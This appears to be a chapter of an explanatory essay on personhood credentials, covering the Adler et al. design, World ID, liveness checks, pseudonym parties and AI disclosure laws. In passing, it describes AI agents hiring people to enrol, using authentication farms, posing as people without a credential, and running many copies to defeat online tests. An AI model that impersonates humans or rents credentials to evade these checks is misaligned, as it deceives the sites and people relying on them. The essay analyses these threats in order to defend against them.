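In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which person. Their definition requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody can trace where the holder uses it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

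Suppose Ana wants to join a forum that accepts these credentials. She first enrols with an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer has to establish that she is a person and that she hasn't enrolled before. It can check an official document, measure a unique physical feature such as her iris, or rely on people it already trusts to vouch for her. Vouching is weakest at preventing duplicates, because Ana could ask her colleagues to vouch for one credential and her relatives for another.

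The issuer then lets Ana add one public key to its list of valid keys. Her phone keeps the matching private key, a number that nobody else sees. The issuer can record that someone has used Ana's passport number to enrol, without recording which key she added.

When Ana joins the forum, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching some key on the list. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum learns that Ana holds a valid credential, but not which one.

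The forum also needs to know whether she has joined before. Her phone therefore computes a number called a nullifier, which in a simple version would be

*N* = *H*(*k*, *s*),

where *k* is her private key, *s* is the name of the site and *H* is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Ana gets the same *N* every time she visits the forum, so the forum can refuse her a second account. At a dating site *s* is different, so *N* is too, and the two sites can't match their records. The calculation has to use the private key. If it used the public one, the issuer could compute *N* for every key on its list and find Ana's.

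The proof hides Ana only among the other people on the list. If the list has six million keys, the forum learns very little about who she is, but if a club issued only 40 keys, the forum can narrow her identity down to 40 people. The proof also doesn't hide her network address or browser, which sites already use to track visitors.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, so that nobody depends on a single organisation. This loosens the limit on accounts per person, since someone could enrol with each issuer. If a forum accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, a person can have three accounts, and anyone who wants a thousand needs credentials from at least 334 people. That is still much harder than paying a dollar or less to have a thousand CAPTCHAs solved.

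The design relies on two things that Adler and colleagues say AI can't do: pass for a person offline and break modern cryptography. But an agent doesn't have to attend enrolment if it can pay someone who will. Marketplaces where agents hire people already exist, so the scarcity of credentials depends on how many people are willing to rent theirs out.

### World ID in use

World ID is the best-known system of this kind. World, formerly Worldcoin, uses a device called the orb to photograph people's irises and check that they haven't enrolled before. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that developed the system. Several people who wrote *Personhood credentials* worked at OpenAI, and someone at Tools for Humanity advised them, but they stated that they weren't endorsing World ID and didn't assess whether it meets their requirements.

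Worldcoin announced six million sign-ups in July 2024. In April 2026, World said in a Business Wire release that people had used World ID more than 450 million times. That figure doesn't measure how many people used it. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

World has since concentrated on businesses. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in October 2026 World announced that Zoom and several financial companies, including Bain Capital and VanEck Funds, were adopting its technology. On a Zoom call, an app uses a participant's phone camera to check them against the encrypted record from the orb, and a blue badge appears beside them if they pass. The financial companies will keep orbs in their offices to enrol staff. *World brings biometric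 proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes the banking tools as a combination of credentials, checks on AI agents and liveness checks, which test that a living person is in front of the camera at that moment.

The Zoom badge covers more than Ana's credential does. It indicates that the participant is present and, as Nusca describes it, that they are who they say they are. A company may want that on a call about a payment, but checking identity means the participant is no longer anonymous.

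World's AgentKit also lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an AI agent, which can then prove that a unique person backs it without revealing who that is (The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* lists OpenClaw among the supported agents. OpenClaw also ran the agents on Moltbook, so a similar check there could have shown how many people were behind the accounts, but not whether a person or an agent chose what to post.

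### Privacy objections and the company's replies

Privacy groups object to systems like World ID mainly because people can't replace an iris as they would a stolen password. Regulators in several countries have investigated or restricted World's work, and some later lifted their restrictions.

In January 2026, Tools for Humanity emailed the Spanish data protection agency, AEPD, about its plans in Spain. According to AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026), the company said it did so to be transparent and to show that it complied with the law. On 13 February, days before a planned relaunch in Barcelona, the agency warned that the company's iris scans could violate EU data protection law. The warning was preventive, and the agency did not fine the company or find that it had broken the law (PPC Land, *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*). The company postponed the relaunch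 (MLex, *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says*, 2026).

In October 2025, Colombia's regulator went further and ordered World Foundation and Tools for Humanity to stop processing personal data in the country. It later confirmed the order after the companies challenged it (Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure*). Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*, reports that the regulator also warned that the ruling binds any foreign company that processes Colombians' data.

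World responds to privacy concerns by saying that it can't read the encrypted records and doesn't keep a central database of individuals. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable" and that people don't have to give the company their photo. Publishing the design lets experts look for flaws, but Adler and colleagues note that it doesn't fully solve the problem of trusting the hardware, since someone using an orb can't tell whether it matches the published design. Encrypting the records also doesn't address objections to scanning people's irises in the first place.

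### What happens after the check

If Ana proves to a forum in January that she is a person, the forum still can't tell who is using her account in June. She might have lent the account to a friend, sold it, or handed it to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a site lets people use one credential for many accounts. People would verify one account after another and pass each to an AI, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for programs.

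A site that allows only one account per person can still face this problem on a smaller scale. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating app that forbids members to delegate their conversations to an agent. The app can't use the credential to enforce this rule, so they suggest looking for signs of delegation, such as activity at all hours of the day. Timing evidence therefore remains useful after a credential check, but it has the same weaknesses as before.

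Sites can repeat the check. Suppose 10,000 members each spend 20 seconds on a face scan, the scan wrongly rejects 1% of genuine account holders each time, and members who sell their accounts are equally likely to do so on any day.

| How often | Members' time per year | Average time until a sold account faces a check | Members wrongly rejected at least once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 56 hours | 6 months | 1% |
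| Monthly | 667 hours | 15 days | 11% |
| Daily | 20,300 hours | 12 hours | 97% |

The figures in the last column hold only if rejections are independent. In practice, a scanner may keep rejecting the same people, so fewer members would be affected, but some would be locked out repeatedly.

Repeated checks can catch account buyers who can no longer reach the seller, but they don't catch rentals where the owner scans her face whenever the site asks. Even daily checks would take her only about two hours a year, and an agent could use the account the rest of the time. Short expiry dates have the same weakness, although they limit how long a stolen credential remains useful.

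A site could instead require a new liveness check only before an important action, such as changing a password or moving money. This takes most users a few seconds a month. But synthetic faces can increasingly copy the poses and head movements that older checks require, and a person who passes may not know what they are approving. Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that a check should tie deliberate approval to a specific action. A screen that shows "Pay €4,000 to J. Smith" before the scan does this better than one that only asks the user to confirm they are human. But if an agent requests approval forty times a day, its owner will probably stop reading the screen.

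When people are allowed to use agents, it may make more sense to verify the person each agent acts for, called its principal. If a credential links an agent to its principal, the principal doesn't have to be present for every message, and a site can suspend a principal whose agents misbehave. The site can also see when several agents share a principal. On an auction site, this would expose a seller who uses five agents to bid up their own item. Identity systems for agents may also specify what the agents have permission to do (Singal, 2026, *Who verifies the verifier?*). The software company Okta plans a product called Human Principal that works with World ID (TechIntelPro, *World ID scales proof of human across digital platforms in AI era*).

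An anonymous credential still doesn't help someone who loses money to an agent get compensation, because they usually need to know the name of the agent's principal to sue. An agent's credential also doesn't show that its principal read a particular message, and it does nothing about agents that pose as people and never present a credential.

### Being in one place at a time

Simultaneous ceremonies instead rely on the fact that a person can't attend two events at once. The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed "pseudonym parties", at which people gather in person at an agreed time. The organisers close the doors, then give each person one token as they leave. Towns can hold parties simultaneously, so nobody can collect a token from two of them. The organisers don't need names, documents or iris scans.

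Parties can start at different times, as long as the difference is shorter than the journey between them. If two towns are an hour apart by car, someone could attend one party and reach another whose doors close 90 minutes later. A worldwide party would fall at an inconvenient hour in some places. When it's noon in London in January, it's 7 a.m. in New York and 1 a.m. in Auckland.

If the tokens expire at the next party, a seller has to attend each one to get a new token, which shortens the time between check and use. But anyone who is ill, working, caring for a child or far from a venue can't get one. A person can also attend honestly and then rent out the token, as with any other credential.

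Idena, a blockchain project, moved the idea online. Its members log in at the same time and solve picture puzzles within a short time limit, so that one person has no time to take the test for several accounts. Adler and colleagues cite estimates of several thousand members in 2022, far fewer than Worldcoin had two years later.

The online version relies on the limits of human attention instead of the limits of the human body, and AI doesn't share those limits. If a program can solve one set of puzzles in time, its operator can run a hundred copies in the same session. The shared starting time then no longer stops one person from posing as many, and the test depends entirely on having puzzles that AI can't solve in time. General-purpose models have become good at many ordinary CAPTCHAs, but Idena's puzzles are different, so those results don't transfer directly. The ability to run many copies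 is a strong reason to doubt that an online ceremony can still establish uniqueness, but it isn't evidence that agents have taken over Idena's sessions. AI doesn't undermine an in-person party in the same way.

### The case against verifying everyone

If every site required a personhood credential, people who couldn't get one would lose access to much of the internet. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep one. Iris scans would let some of these people get a credential, but only where the equipment is available and legal. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics.

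People may also speak less freely if they fear that a credential links their posts to their name. The cryptography can prevent this, but few users can check that a site has implemented it correctly, and a dishonest site could ask users for a photo of their passport, claiming to need it to renew the credential. Adler and colleagues argue for credentials partly because governments and companies overwhelmed by AI accounts might otherwise demand everyone's legal identity. This is a reasonable argument for offering credentials where a site would otherwise ask for a passport, but it is less persuasive where a site currently asks for nothing.

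Making credentials optional helps, but perhaps less than it seems. Adler and colleagues argue that if trustworthy principals can verify their agents, people will become suspicious of unverified agents. The same reasoning applies to people. Once most of a forum's members have a badge, readers may assume that anyone without one is a bot, and a dissident who stays unverified for safety will be easier to dismiss.

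Verification can also protect people whom detectors misjudge. Adler and colleagues describe a man who lost his fluent speech after an illness and now uses an AI version of his own voice to talk on the phone. Companies that screen out synthetic voices keep blocking him. A credential would let him show that he is a person without explaining his medical history.

### Requiring AI systems to identify themselves

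Governments can put the burden on those who run AI systems instead of asking everyone else to prove they are human. The EU now does this through the AI Act, whose transparency rules took effect in August 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it's obvious. It also requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public. The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, so it treats approving a text much like writing it.

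California's disclosure duties are narrower. Since July 2019, state law has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since January 2026, another law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was. Neither law generally requires an agent that sends an email to disclose that it's an AI.

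Disclosure places almost no burden on ordinary users and doesn't collect their data, but fraudsters can ignore it. Widespread compliance would also make the remaining agents harder to find. With agents at 1% of respondents, about a third of the flags from the survey detector described earlier were right. If nine in ten of those agents identified themselves, only about 5% of its flags would be right. A site would then have far fewer hidden agents, but it should be even more cautious about accusing anyone.

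### A forum, a survey and a bank transfer

Suppose a forum's main worry is that one campaigner will run 300 accounts to make an opinion look popular. The forum needs evidence that each person has only a few accounts, but it doesn't need to know who they are. It could accept credentials from three issuers and reserve voting for verified accounts, while still letting everyone else post. Each person could then have at most three voting accounts, so the campaigner would need credentials from at least 100 people to cast 300 votes. This wouldn't stop a member from posting AI-written arguments. The Zurich researchers on Reddit, for example, reviewed every comment themselves, so there was a real person to verify. The forum could require members to label such posts, but some members won't do it.

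Each person should answer a survey only once and in their own words. A credential helps prevent repeat answers, because the survey's name can serve as *s* and a second attempt would produce the same number. However, requiring a credential could distort the results more than agents do. Suppose 10% of the population has no credential, and 40% of them support a policy, compared with 60% of everyone else. True support is 58%, but a survey of credential holders would show 60%. If the survey were open to everyone, and agents that always said yes made up 1% of respondents, it would show 58.4%. The researcher would do better to make the credential optional, ask permission to record typing, and call only the respondents whose answers look suspicious.

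For a bank transfer, proof of personhood is almost useless, since a thief is also a person. The bank needs to know that the account holder is present and has approved this payment. It could ask for a face check on the customer's own phone, with the amount and recipient shown on the screen, and offer another method to customers who can't use a camera. For a large payment to a new recipient, it could also wait a day before sending the money. A delay can help the people checking a payment as much as it helps an agent, because it gives the customer time to ask someone else about the request.

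Even so, a customer who believes a lie can pass every check. The employee deceived by the fake finance chief was a real person who meant to make the payment, and the person who needed checking was the supposed chief.
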